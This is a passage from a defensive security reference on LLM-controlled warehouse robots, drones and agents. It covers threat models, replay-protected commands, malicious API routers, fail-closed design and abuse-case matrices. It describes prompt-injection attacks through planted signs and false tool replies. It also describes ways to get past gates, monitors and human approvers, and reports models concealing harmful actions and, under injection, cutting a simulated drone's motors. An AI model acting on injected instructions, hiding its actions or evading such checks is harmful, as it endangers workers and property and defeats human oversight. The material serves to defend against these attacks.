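CaMeL suits tasks with predictable steps, so it is harder to apply to a robot that has to look around before deciding what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) studies a similar problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their planner writes the whole plan in advance, including branches for what the agent might see. At best, the agents kept a little over half of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could alter what was on the screen to push the agent down the wrong branch. A fake "aisle closed" sign could do the same to a robot whose plan included a detour for closed aisles.

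### Deceiving the person who approves

Both Google's safeguards and a CaMeL policy may ask a human to approve an action, which makes that person a target. Suppose the policy sends the dock 9 delivery to the shift manager for approval. The attacker could email the manager a forged notice about the change of dock, or phone in the voice of the supplier's usual contact.

Zhang and colleagues collect evidence that such forgeries are hard to recognise. In a 2025 Microsoft study, people identified AI-generated images correctly only 62% of the time. Software can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and systems that verify speakers by voice have error rates of up to 23% against good imitations. Staff can no longer rely on spelling mistakes to spot fraudulent emails.

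None of these figures measures how often someone approving a robot's plan would be fooled. The manager knows the supplier and may find the request odd even if the voice is perfect. But the manager may also be busy, and a delivery to a different dock isn't very unusual.

The model's explanation can add to the deception. If the manager asks why the crates are going to dock 9, a model that has accepted the planted sentence will cite the supplier's instructions. That explanation would match the email and the phone call, because the same attacker is behind all three. The model may also leave out the suspicious part. In the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely carried out the harmful action, but in about 24% of the cases where it did, it also met the concealment and other criteria.

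The approval screen should therefore replace the model's summary with the destination and its source, both as recorded by software the model can't write to. For an unusual destination, the manager can call the supplier on the number in the contract. That check works even if the manager can't tell a cloned voice from a real one.

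## Network adversaries: altered, replayed and blocked messages

Some attackers interfere with the messages that pass between the robot, the edge server and the services the server relies on, without writing anything for the model or the shift manager to read. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gives the standard description of this attacker. The attacker can obtain any message on the network and is also a legitimate user, who can start a conversation with anyone and receive messages from anyone. But the attacker can't break the encryption, change the public list of keys, or learn another user's private key. *The Dolev-Yao model*, a section of a textbook on security protocols, lists the attacker's abilities as deleting, replaying, faking and redirecting messages.

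An attacker who can intercept and alter messages can sometimes read a secret without breaking any encryption. In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice encrypts a secret with Bob's public key and writes her name on the outside. Bob's software confirms receipt by encrypting the same secret for the person named there. If the attacker replaces Alice's name with their own, Bob's software sends back the secret in a form the attacker can decrypt.

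1. The attacker intercepts Alice's message.
2. The attacker replaces her name with their own and forwards the message.
3. Bob's software decrypts the secret, encrypts it for the attacker and sends it back.
4. The attacker decrypts it.

Putting the sender's name inside the encryption fixes this. Surprisingly, adding another layer of encryption to the fixed protocol makes it breakable again, which is why Dolev and Yao distrust informal arguments that a protocol is secure.

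Their definition of security covers only whether the attacker learns the secret. A robot's owner has more to fear from an attacker who learns nothing but gets the robot to obey an old command. The owner can use the same attacker model but needs a definition of security that requires the robot to carry out only commands that the orchestrator sent, unaltered and while they still apply.

### The robot's four links

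| Link | Read | Alter or insert | Replay | Delay or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Learn destinations and delivery times | Add an instruction to a genuine task | Repeat yesterday's delivery request | Hold back an alert, or the operator's request to stop |
| Edge server and model provider | Collect scene descriptions and safety rules | Replace the plan | Return an old plan for a scene that has changed | Leave the robot without new plans |
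| Edge server and tools | Learn what the robot is looking for | Supply a false map | Supply last week's map, from before an aisle closed | Stall the planning |
| Edge server and robot | Track the robot's position | Raise the speed in a movement command | Resend a command that is no longer safe | Keep a stop command from arriving |

The attacker might also set up a wireless access point that imitates the edge server's, a threat that Nagaraja and colleagues list for the last link. If the robot connects to the fake access point, the attacker can do everything in that row without intercepting anything.

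Dolev and Yao assume that the attacker is a legitimate user of the network. This matters in a warehouse, where contractors' laptops and pickers' tablets may share a network with the robot. The robot shouldn't accept a command just because it came from a device on that network.

### Protecting a command, step by step

With mutual authentication, the robot and the edge server both present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys, whereas an ordinary website requires this only of the server. A false access point therefore can't pass as the edge server, and a laptop can't pass as the robot.

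The two sides then agree on fresh encryption keys, which TLS uses to keep the messages private and unaltered. TLS also numbers the pieces of data in a connection, so the receiver rejects a copied piece. A piece copied into a later connection is rejected too, because that connection uses different keys.

That protection ends wherever the connection ends. Commands may pass through a relay that decrypts each message and encrypts it again for the next stretch, and whoever controls the relay can keep a copy. The orchestrator therefore signs the command itself, together with the details that limit its use:

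command = (robot, mission, counter, action, expiry time)

The counter goes up by one with each command. Before moving, the robot checks that the signature is valid, the command is for this robot and mission, the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, and the command hasn't expired.

Suppose that at 10:00:00 the orchestrator sends command 57 of mission 418, "proceed across the forklift lane", which expires at 10:00:05. The robot crosses safely. At 10:03:00 it is waiting to cross back as a forklift approaches, and an attacker who controls the relay resends command 57.

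The signature is genuine and mission 418 is still running, so command 57 passes both checks. But the robot has since accepted command 81, and it refuses command 57 because 57 is not higher than 81. Command 57 would also fail the expiry check, since it expired almost three minutes earlier.

The two checks overlap here, but other versions of the attack get past one of them.

| What the attacker does | Signature | Mission | Counter | Expiry |
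|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resends 57 after the robot has accepted 81 | Passes | Passes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Blocks 57 the first time, then delivers it three minutes later, before any newer command | Passes | Passes | Passes | Refuses |
| Resends 57 to a robot whose clock is five minutes slow | Passes | Passes | Refuses | Passes |
| Resends 57 in mission 419, where the count has restarted and reached 12 | Passes | Refuses | Passes | Refuses |
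| Resends 57 with a later expiry time written in | Refuses | Passes | Refuses | Passes |

The robot has to keep the counter through a restart, or an attacker who can make it reboot could replay old commands. The server also must not reuse mission numbers.

A short expiry time limits how long an attacker can delay a command and still have it accepted, but if it is too short, the robot will reject genuine commands on a slow network. As a rough guide to the delays, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, report median round trips of 172 to 502 milliseconds for drone commands in simulation. The models' median decision times were longer, at 0.65 to 3.05 seconds per turn.

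An expiry time that starts at signing doesn't cover the time the model takes to produce a command. The robot could receive a command that is half a second old but based on a view of the lane from four seconds earlier. A careful design would also record when the cameras captured the scene and reject plans based on old images.

### What a secure connection can't show

These protections establish who sent a command and that nobody changed it, but not that the command is safe. If the orchestrator signs a plan that would drive the robot into a shelf, the robot will find the signature valid and carry out the plan.

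Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a conceptual book that reports no experiments, gives three assumptions behind a guarantee based on signed authorisation. Every path to execution must include a correct check, the keys must be intact, and the action carried out must be identical to the one checked. A maintenance port on the robot that accepts unsigned commands would break the first assumption. Even when all three hold, they guarantee only that every action carries a verified authorisation.

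A compromised tool server still has a valid certificate. If it sends the robot a map that shows a closed aisle as open, the secure connection will deliver the false map intact. The connection will also deliver hostile instructions hidden in a tool's response.

The edge server can limit the damage by checking the data against information it already has. In one set of simulated flights by Ramos Silva and Burke, models queried Google Maps for the nearest hospital and flew a drone there. The drone's server rejected every coordinate outside its permitted area. A false coordinate inside the area would presumably have been accepted, since the boundary check doesn't verify the hospital's location.

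Checking the format of tool calls provides even less protection. Ramos Silva and Burke cite tests of the Device Context Protocol, a scheme for connecting models to small devices. The standard format checks of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rejected none of 138 attempts to use a capability that had not been granted, and only 1% of prompt-injection attempts. The newer Device Context Protocol, which also restricts capabilities and ranges of values, rejected all of the capability attempts and 78% of the injection attempts. The comparison comes from the newer protocol's own evaluation, but the MCP result is unsurprising because a forbidden request can still be correctly formatted.

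The owner's secure connection ends at the model provider, so it doesn't cover the calls that the model makes from there, which the owner can't see. The false policy in the poisoned knowledge base described earlier reached the model through such a call. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that these calls can also leak mission details if planted text gets the model to query an attacker's server. The owner could prevent these calls by turning off the provider's tools, where the provider allows it.

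### Routers that can rewrite a plan

Many agents reach their models through a router, a service that forwards requests to several providers so that the customer needs only one address, one key and one bill. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that this creates a serious weakness because the router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider, so it can read every prompt and reply. Both connections are valid, so the client can't tell whether a reply is the one the provider sent.

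*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes four attacks, drawing on *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), a measurement study by Liu, Shou and colleagues. A malicious router can rewrite a tool call, or replace a software package in an installation command with a harmful one that has a similar name. It can limit either change to chosen conditions, so that an auditor's test requests come back unaltered. It can also copy passwords and keys from the traffic without changing anything. *Where Is the Cost* reports that Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in actual use.

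A router could change the destination in the robot's plan from dock 4 to dock 9. The gate would allow the altered plan if the robot may visit both docks, and the edge server's log would show dock 9 as the model's proposal. Liu and colleagues tested client-side defences, including policy gates, anomaly screening and a response log, and found that an attacker could evade each of them.

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router that hides the text of messages from the company running it. The encrypted connection ends in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. Before the client sends a prompt, it checks a hardware-signed fingerprint of the code in the enclave. The router's operator can still see details such as the length and timing of messages. All four attacks worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds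 per request.

The design assumes an honest provider and model and sound hardware, and the operator can still make requests fail. The fingerprint shows only which code is running, so someone has to read that code and decide whether to trust it. The trusted path is 851 lines long. In a small trial, two AI coding agents looked for ten planted faults; one found eight and the other found all ten. An owner who uses only one model could avoid the problem by connecting to the provider directly.

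### A drone interface and its open risks

Ramos Silva and Burke's DroneServer, which lets language models command drones, is a rare example of a physical system whose designers included the network in their threat model. It uses MCP to communicate with the program that runs the model, and MAVLink, the common messaging standard for open-source drones, to communicate with the aircraft.

They run all their components on a private encrypted network with no ports open to the public internet. The program that runs the model is inside this network and makes outgoing calls to the provider, so nobody outside needs to connect in. On 4 September 2026 they scanned all 65,535 TCP ports on each of five machines from outside, and none responded. They consider their evidence for UDP weaker, because a UDP service may ignore unexpected messages.

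Before locking the system down, the team scanned it from outside and found that one of its drone simulators accepted commands from anyone on the internet. The team also found that ports published by Docker, a common tool for packaging software, bypassed the host machine's firewall.

The server then checks the caller's permissions, the altitude and speed, and a geofence (a boundary on where the drone may fly) for each command that arrives. Dangerous commands also need a single-use confirmation token that expires quickly. If an internal error occurs during these checks, the server blocks the command. The checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call.

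Ramos Silva and Burke wrote 29 test cases, which included forged, expired and replayed tokens and tokens issued for a different command. The server behaved as specified in all 29, including four where the correct response was to allow the command. In another 110 simulated trials, the model received an operator's request to fly 50 kilometres away. The model declined in 48 of them, and the geofence blocked the attempt in the other 62.

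The tokens failed differently, because the server sends each one to its client in the same reply that warns of the consequences, where the model can read it. Under prompt injection, some models requested a token, used it correctly and cut the simulated drone's motors. Replay protection couldn't help, because the token was new and the authorised client had sent it. Ramos Silva and Burke propose a second confirmation over a channel the model can't write to, but they haven't built this.

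They also flew real drones in netted cages, with a human safety pilot ready to take over. Models completed 25 of 27 scored trials. In one demonstration, the server rejected a target 30 metres outside the fence while the drone was in the air, and the drone held its position.

These results provide little evidence about attackers on the network. All 29 cases concern what a client might send, and none involves an attacker altering or jamming the link between the server and the aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that they wrote the cases themselves and had no outside team attack the system. Their threat model is also narrower than Dolev and Yao's, because it leaves out a fully compromised device inside the private network. If such a device could reach an aircraft's control link directly, it would bypass the server's checks.

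They leave several other risks unresolved, including injection through outside tool servers, their reliance on the company that coordinates the private network, and an unsigned audit log. Some of their models were available only through a routing broker, so a second company could read the prompts and flight data. They discuss this as a loss of confidentiality, but the research on routers suggests a risk to integrity too, because a malicious broker could change the commands.

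### When the gate, monitor or log is out of reach

Encryption and signatures can't prevent jamming, so the owner has to decide beforehand what the robot will do when it can't reach its gate, monitor or log server. It can stop (fail closed) or continue without that control (fail open).

If the robot stops, the distance it covers after losing the link is roughly

d = vT + v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed, T is how long it waits before braking, and a is its deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a one-second wait and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it travels about 2.6 metres. With a ten-second wait it travels about 16 metres. If it fails open, it may drive the rest of its route with nothing checking it.

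Stopping also creates problems. Anyone with a jammer could halt every delivery, and a robot that stops wherever it is may block a forklift lane. Ordinary wireless dropouts also stop the robot, and if this happens several times a shift, staff will be tempted to lengthen the wait before it stops or disable the automatic stop.

The owner can at least make sure that blocking messages never keeps the robot moving. The server can send a signed permission to move that lasts one second, and renew it while all is well, instead of relying on a stop command that an attacker can block. If the renewals stop arriving, the robot stops when its last permission expires. The permissions also need counters and expiry times, or an attacker could replay old ones.

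A drone can't stop by cutting its motors, because it would fall. When a drone's flight data is missing or out of date, DroneServer still accepts commands to land, return, hold position or make an emergency stop, but refuses commands that start a flight or a new movement. A ground robot could similarly refuse new routes but still use its own sensors to brake or creep to a parking spot.

Losing the planner is less serious than losing the safety controls. Ramos Silva and Burke killed the program commanding a simulated drone mid-survey. For 243 seconds nothing was connected to the server, and the drone reached four more points on its mission. Continuing was reasonable because the server had already checked the route and was still monitoring the flight. If the server had failed too, the drone would still have flown on, but without the server's responses to a low battery or a geofence breach.

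For the agent that pays invoices, stopping usually costs less than continuing without the gate. A payment that goes out a day late may incur a fee, but one made without the gate may be impossible to recover. The agent can still read invoices and prepare payments while it waits. Stopping can do harm when a task is half finished, for example if the agent is moving supplier records and has deleted the old copies but not yet written the new ones. The agent should therefore check that its controls are available before it starts a step that would be dangerous to abandon.

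The best choice also depends on which control is missing. These are reasonable defaults:

| Out of reach | Moving robot | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Accept no new route, and brake or creep to a safe place under onboard limits | Hold payments, but keep reading and drafting |
| Monitor | Slow down at once, then stop if the link doesn't return within seconds | Hold anything that staff couldn't undo |
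| Log server | Finish the current delivery, save entries onboard, then wait | Save entries locally up to a set limit, then hold payments |

Losing the log server doesn't make the next movement more dangerous, so a short period without it is tolerable. That period should have a limit, because someone who wants to act without leaving a record has a reason to block the log first.

The robot's most urgent controls shouldn't depend on a link. On the real drones, one decision by the model and the command that followed took at least 1.9 seconds on one type of autopilot and at least 4.6 seconds on the other, even without an attacker causing delay. A ground robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover almost 7 metres in 4.6 seconds. A speed limit and an obstacle stop in the robot's own controller would respond much sooner and keep working while someone jammed the link.

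## The abuse-case matrix: tying each threat to controls

An abuse-case matrix is a table that shows a robot's owner which controls deal with which threats. It has a row for each way harm could come about and a column for each control. The rows follow a method that McDermott and Fox described in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (1999), which they meant to be usable by developers without a background in security.

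### What belongs in an abuse case

Designers often describe a system's purpose through use cases. A use case is a complete interaction between the system and someone outside it, such as a customer withdrawing money from a cash machine. An abuse case is a complete interaction that ends in actual harm to the system, one of its users or someone else with a stake in it.

McDermott and Fox give the example of an attacker who learns a session key, which encrypts a single conversation. This is not yet an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to read a message or change any data. It becomes one if the attacker posts the key on a public website.

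By this rule, "prompt injection" is not a row in the robot's matrix, because an injected sentence does no damage if the model ignores it or the gate refuses the resulting plan. The row has to trace the chain of events through to a harm, such as a crate going missing or the robot hitting someone. Such rows take longer to write, but a team can use them to ask where each control would break the chain.

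An abuse case also names the least privilege needed to cause the harm. Anyone with total control of a computer can do anything on it, so a case that assumes total control is little help in choosing defences. McDermott and Fox start from the smallest abuse of privilege that would work, then list the range up to the strongest attacker the team intends to deal with. In their main example, an intruder wants to read the exercises in a university lab where students practise attacks over the internet. The description lists six levels of abuse, from using one student's session to installing altered system software with an administrator's rights.

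The actor's description covers resources, skills and objectives. The lab has two kinds of outsider. A "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and will spend about 24 hours on an attack. A "Nazgul" has an organisation's budget, may be able to rehearse on a copy of the system, and may spend 90 days. A student who might copy another's work is listed separately as "Malicious Student", so that the ordinary student role doesn't imply suspicion. According to the paper, customers can be very sensitive about insider threats.

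Once a design exists, the team tries to refute each abuse case by showing that the actor could not complete it. A formal proof is a stronger refutation than an informal read through the code. The team can also test the system with people who have the same skills and resources as the actor. Any case the team can't refute is a residual risk, which the customer can weigh against changing or dropping a feature.

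McDermott and Fox deliberately leave their models incomplete and somewhat ambiguous to keep them simple for customers. They say this makes the models unsuitable for systems that need high assurance. A team should therefore treat a finished set of abuse cases as a good basis for discussion and testing, but not as a proof.

### Connecting misuse to defences

Sindre and Opdahl's *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* describes a similar idea, the misuse case. McDermott and Fox draw abuse cases in separate diagrams, whereas a misuse-case diagram shows attacks and legitimate functions together. Lines labelled "prevents" or "detects" run from defensive functions, such as encryption or monitoring, to the attacks they counter.

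Their written template has fields for what the misuse depends on, where the system could catch it, and the worst outcome if it succeeds. The dependencies are useful because removing one can stop the misuse without any new defence. In their example, a criminal steals the password of an online shop's operator. The attack depends on the operator being able to log in over the network, so the shop could prevent it by disabling network logins for the operator.

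Sindre and Opdahl advise against working out the defences too early, because what a customer wants to prevent is a requirement, while how to prevent it is a design decision. For a matrix, this means listing the threats in the rows before choosing the controls for the columns. A team that starts from the products it has already bought will tend to think of the attacks those products stop.

*Misuse Cases* (Alexander, 2003) labels the lines "threatens" and "mitigates" instead. A thief threatens a driver's use of a car, and locking the car mitigates the threat. The thief then breaks the lock and shorts the ignition, so the designer adds a lock on the transmission. The attacker can also be something with no intentions, such as icy weather that makes the car skid, so the matrix can include a row for a model that fails on its own.

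Sindre and Opdahl later adopted the new labels. In *An extended misuse case notation*, Røstad approves of the change because a countermeasure rarely removes a threat. That seems right, but "mitigates" also obscures the useful distinction between preventing an attack and recording it, since the word applies to both a lock that keeps a thief out and a camera that films the theft.

Her own extension adds insiders and vulnerabilities to the diagram. An insider is a misuser who belongs to an authorised group, such as the system's users, its developers or the organisation's employees. A line labelled "exploit" connects an attack to the vulnerability it uses.

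Røstad illustrates this with hospital records. Staff can normally open only the records of patients on their own ward. In an emergency there may be no time to register a patient on the right ward, so staff can override the restriction. Because the override must always be available, a curious employee can use it to read records they have no reason to see. Røstad therefore marks emergency access as a vulnerability, even though it works as designed.

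She attaches two countermeasures, audits and staff training on what counts as misuse. Neither stops an employee from opening a record. Removing the override would prevent this, but it could keep a doctor from seeing information urgently needed to treat a patient. The hospital therefore has to accept some snooping as a residual risk and try to catch it afterwards.

### From lines to cells

Six abuse cases and five controls could need 30 lines in a diagram. A table is easier to read, and a missing defence shows up as an empty cell. To turn the diagram into a matrix, the team replaces each "mitigates" line with one of four more exact verbs:

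- Prevents: the control breaks the interaction before any harm.
- Detects: the control raises an alarm while someone can still act on it.
- Limits: harm may still happen, but the control makes it smaller or less likely.
- Records: the control leaves evidence for later.

In Røstad's hospital, auditing records the snooping but detects it only if somebody reads the audit trail promptly. Training doesn't fit any of the four verbs well, since at best it deters people.

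Each filled cell also needs to state the assumption its control depends on. The team then checks whether the actor in that row could make the assumption false. If so, the team can't rely on the control against that actor. Each row ends with the evidence that its controls work and the risk that remains when they do.

### A matrix for the robot

The matrix below is this reference's own illustration. Nobody has tested it on a real robot, and a different design would need different entries.

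The authenticated link covers the edge server's connections to the robot and to outside tools, and includes signed commands with counters and expiry times. The gate runs on the edge server and checks each command against a signed policy. The monitor runs on the robot, measures only the robot's speed and distance from nearby objects, and can apply the brakes. Two people must approve any policy change that gives the robot more freedom. The edge server sends log entries to another company, which holds the log.

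| Abuse case | Authenticated link | Gate | Monitor | Two-person policy approval | Externally held log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator loosens the speed limit, and the robot hits a picker | Nothing | Nothing | Limits, if the administrator can't change its separate speed cap | Prevents, if the gate rejects a policy with only one signature | Records the edit, if policy changes go to the log |
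| A picker sends the robot into the medicine store without the right to, and medicine goes missing | Nothing | Prevents, if the requester's name comes from the login system | Nothing | Nothing | Records the request, if entries name the requester |
| A sign in camera view redirects a delivery, and a thief collects it | Nothing | Prevents, if the policy requires the dock to match the order | Nothing | Nothing | Records the sign's text, if entries include the scene description |
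| A tool returns a false site policy that suspends obstacle avoidance, and the robot hits a rack | Prevents, but only if someone forged the reply in transit | Prevents, if its rules never come from tools | Limits, if no command can turn off its obstacle stop | Prevents, but only if someone tries to add the false rule to the gate's policy | Records the reply, if the lookup went through the edge server |
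| An attacker replays an old command, and the robot drives into a forklift's path | Prevents, if the robot's counter survives a restart | Nothing | Limits, if its sensors pick up the forklift in time | Nothing | Records the replay, if the robot reports every command it receives |
| The model proposes an unsafe route unprompted, and the robot hits a rack | Nothing | Prevents, if the gate's map shows the rack | Limits, if its sensors can detect the rack | Nothing | Records the plan, if proposals go to the log |

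Each row ends with two more columns:

| Abuse case | Evidence to keep | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loosened speed limit | A test in which the gate refused a policy with one signature, and the robot's measured top speed | The second person signs without reading the change |
| Request beyond the user's rights | Requests for every restricted area from every type of account, with the gate's decisions | A picker uses a colleague's unlocked tablet |
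| Sign with an instruction | Trials with many different wordings, including the ones that worked | The sign asks for something the policy allows, such as a long detour |
| False site policy | A trial with a planted false rule, and the distance at which the robot stopped | The monitor's sensors miss an overhanging load |
| Replayed command | Replay trials, some of them straight after a restart | An attacker delays a command by less than its expiry time |
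| Unsafe route, no attacker | Repeated runs of the same tasks, with every route the gate refused | Someone has moved a rack since the last map update, and the sensors miss it |

The link's column has four empty cells because the harmful command in those rows comes from the orchestrator itself. Against a false site policy, the link helps only if someone tampered with the reply in transit. It doesn't help if the tool's own database is wrong or if the model made the lookup from the provider's servers. The link is the main defence only against replay, and only if the robot keeps its counter through a restart.

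The gate's cell is empty for the administrator because the administrator has changed the rule that the gate applies, and for the replayed command because that command reaches the robot without passing through the gate again. For the picker, the gate needs a name that the model can't write, and for the unsafe route it needs an up-to-date map. The false site policy can't affect the gate if the gate takes its rules only from the signed policy.

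The sign that sends the robot to the thief's dock is harder to deal with, because the robot is allowed to go there. The gate can refuse the trip only if it has a rule that deliveries must match their orders. A sign that sent the robot to the right dock by a very slow route would not break that rule.

The monitor does nothing about the picker or the sign, because in both cases the robot drives safely to the wrong place. Its other four cells are marked "limits" because it brakes only when the robot is already close to something. A person who steps out from behind a rack may leave it too little room to stop.

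Two-person approval covers changes to the policy, so it does nothing in the four rows where nobody tries to change the policy. In the false-site-policy row, it matters only if someone wants to make the tool's rule permanent. Its "prevents" rating against the administrator holds only if the administrator can write to the policy file and do little else. An administrator who also holds the orchestrator's signing key could sign a fast command directly and bypass both the gate and the second approver. The team should give that version of the attack its own row.

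The log's highest rating is "records" because its entries help only after somebody reads them. A reviewer watching entries as they arrived might detect some of these cases, but would have little time to act, since a trip to the medicine store takes only a few minutes. Each cell also depends on what the log receives, and ensuring that the log is complete is a separate problem. Replay is the hardest case to log because the edge server never sent the copy, so only the robot can report it, and an attacker who controls the link could block the report.

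Counting filled cells would be misleading. The false site policy has entries in every column, but two of them apply only to special versions of the attack. The sign has two entries, and only one could prevent the theft.

### Two matrices from 2026

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes an eleven-row matrix for the controlled environments in which developers test robots, industrial controllers and software agents. Each row lists controls that prevent a threat, controls that detect and respond to it, the records that would show the controls worked, and the residual risk.

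One row covers an attacker who injects commands into the connection between a controller and physical equipment. Preventive controls include lists of allowed commands, signed commands and physical interlocks. Detection and response measures include a command audit and an emergency stop. The evidence includes the relay wiring and a test of the interlock. The residual risk is that the interlock may not cover a dangerous energy source or a delayed effect.

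The evidence column is the best part of this matrix because it requires more than proof that a control exists. For an emergency stop, Singh and colleagues want a record of what triggered it, how long the relay took, and the motor's final state under load. An owner who knew only that the robot has an emergency stop would not know whether it works within 0.1 seconds or 2 seconds.

They also limit any safety claim to the strength of its weakest necessary evidence. Suppose an agent has done well with simulated web accounts and someone claims it is safe on real ones. However good the test records are, the claim has no support if nothing shows that the permission checks would contain the agent's access to real accounts. In the robot's replay row, this rule would mean that good results for signatures can't make up for never having tested the counter after a restart.

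The other matrix is part of the AAM/5C model, Goujon's proposed architecture for company information systems run partly by agents. It rates six countermeasures against each of nine threats, so a reader can see what each countermeasure does across all the threats. Singh and colleagues group the controls within each row, which makes it hard to tell what a single control, such as command signing, achieves on its own.

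Some of Goujon's cells have two ratings, and the matrix shades them by the lower one. For example, auditing an agent's reasoning trace provides strong evidence about errors and unintended drift, but no protection against an adversary who controls the component that writes the trace. Checking every action is rated "strong" for keeping an agent within its permissions, but this rating doesn't cover abuse of the permissions the agent has.

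The matrix should likewise treat the robot's log separately for each threat. If the model misreads the map, the log entries will probably be accurate and useful. But an attacker who has taken over the edge server controls what the entries say, even if another company stores them.

For two of the nine threats, none of the six countermeasures is strong. One is an insider who holds a valid key and signs a malicious policy, and the other is a compromise of the model provider. Goujon lists both deliberately, reasoning that people can work on a gap they can see. He suggests handling the insider threat by giving keys to different people and requiring two signatures, and the provider threat by verifying which model is being served and testing it regularly with a fixed set of questions.

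Each matrix lacks something the other has, so an owner could combine Goujon's shared columns and split ratings with the evidence and residual risk that Singh and colleagues ask for.

### Faults in the tables

A table is less useful if it names a control without stating the assumption behind it. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) specifies software that checks an agent's actions before they run. Its summary table lists eleven threats with their attack vectors and controls, but has no column for assumptions or residual risk. For a confused deputy, the listed controls are human approval and a check that the action fits the user's request.

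Elsewhere in the same paper, Errico warns that attackers can forge approval prompts and that overloaded reviewers approve requests without much thought. Human approval would fail under those conditions. The paper includes the trust assumptions, but a team that copied only the table would miss them.

A row with several filled cells can also give false confidence if the controls fail together. Singh and colleagues point out that controls remain linked if they share a compromised sensor, clock or source of authority. Suppose the robot's monitor reads its speed cap from the gate's policy file to keep the two consistent. The monitor brakes when an object is 2 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

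At 1.5 metres per second, the robot stops in about 1.4 metres. If an administrator raises the limit to 3 metres per second, it needs about 5.1 metres, so it hits the object while still moving at about 2.5 metres per second. This edit disables the cap in the first row and also weakens the monitor's protection against false site policies and unsafe routes.

The team can list every file, key, sensor, clock and person that each control relies on, then look for any that appear under more than one control, because controls that share a dependency don't fail independently.

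Missing actors are harder to notice because the matrix has no cell for them. In the AAM/5C model, the matrix sets the minimum scope of a quarterly attack exercise and defines which risks the organisation formally accepts, so, as Goujon warns, a threat missing from the matrix is missing from both. Alexander makes a similar point about safety engineering, where nobody works on a failure that nobody imagined.

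The robot's matrix is missing rows for the model provider's staff, for the manufacturer's engineer who can change the monitor's speed cap, and for someone who blocks messages instead of replaying them. Røstad recommends listing potential attackers, outside and inside, as fully as possible before ruling any out as unlikely.

The opposite mistake is to write too many rows. McDermott and Fox would not usually list two password thefts that differ only in the type of command window the thief used. A reasonable test is whether a new row would change at least one cell. A row for the provider's staff passes this test, because they could change the model's behaviour without leaving a sign or a false document for anyone to find.

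Ratings often rest on opinion. Goujon openly labels the AAM/5C ratings as expert judgement, but two experts who disagree have no way to settle the matter. Testing can help with some cells. Goujon cites the standard rule that if a team fixes the number of trials, N, in advance and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N. After 300 trials with planted signs and no wrong deliveries, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. This bound holds only if the trials resemble real attacks.

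Matrices also go out of date. McDermott and Fox suggested in 1999 that 40-bit encryption keys would be enough against a Script Kiddie, but ordinary hardware can now try every such key quickly. Alexander observes that new controls can also create new threats. The robot's external log, for example, gives another company a record of every delivery. A new model can invalidate the trials with signs, so each piece of evidence should carry a date and the versions of the model, prompt and policy that the team tested. The team should test again when any of those versions changes, rather than wait for an annual review.

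Finally, a matrix has no natural place to record how controls disrupt ordinary work. Alexander's diagrams show this with links labelled "conflicts with" and "aggravates". In his example of a web portal, strict security frustrates legitimate users until they look for another service. Warehouse staff can't easily choose another robot, but they may start sharing the one account that the gate never refuses. That would make the "prevents" entry in the second row false, so the team should record how often the gate refuses legitimate requests.

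### Evidence that a matrix helps

Most research on these methods concerns whether people can use them. The thesis *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* used workshops and interviews to study a software development team as it adopted the method. The team found misuse cases easy to learn and use, and the thesis reports good results. In *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*, Sindre and Opdahl (2008) reviewed the work that followed their original proposal and found that some of it extended the technique and some evaluated its applicability.

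This is reasonable evidence that a team can produce misuse cases without much training, but only weak evidence that the resulting system will suffer fewer attacks or accidents, because a method can be pleasant to use and still miss important attacks. The case for adding assumptions, evidence and residual risk to each row rests on argument, so it is weaker still. Singh and colleagues base their framework on existing literature and grade their worked examples by judgement, and Goujon's model has not yet been piloted.

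A matrix might help by exposing false assumptions like the one behind Anthropic's incidents. A cell that read "prevents, if the machines can't reach the internet" would have shown that assumption to someone who could check it with a single web request. But that cell is easy to write in hindsight, and nobody can know whether a busy team would have run the check.

An owner can test their matrix after each accident or near miss by having the team look for the row that describes it. If no row does, the list of actors or abuse cases was incomplete. If the row is there but a control failed, either an assumption was false or the evidence was too weak. If the harm was listed as a residual risk, the matrix was right, and the owner has to decide whether the risk is still acceptable. A single warehouse may have too few incidents for firm conclusions, but companies that use the same robot could pool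 their incident records.

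## Gates and monitors: what they see and what they miss

The robot's matrix has one column for a gate and one for a monitor, but an owner can choose from several kinds of each. What a check can stop depends on the information it receives.

### Four kinds of check

A fixed rule compares the text of a proposed action with a pattern. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a gate made of 174 such rules. A formal policy check applies logical rules to facts about the action, such as who asked for it and what the model had read beforehand. A model-based judge is another language model that reads the proposed action and gives a verdict. A physical safety monitor measures what the robot is doing and does not use the proposal.

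| Check | What it receives | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The text of the action | Anything that matches a listed pattern | The same action in a form nobody listed |
| Formal policy check | Facts about the action, the requester and earlier events | Anything the policy denies, given those facts | Actions described by false or missing facts |
| Model-based judge | The text of the action, sometimes with context | Actions it recognises as dangerous, even without a rule | Actions it misjudges, or text written to mislead it |
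| Physical safety monitor | Speed, position and distance from sensors | Dangerous movement, by braking | A safe trip to the wrong place |

Real checks can combine these types. For example, a formal policy may use a classifier to determine whether a message contains personal data. The policy's logic is still exact, but its verdict is only as reliable as the classifier.

### What a formal guarantee covers

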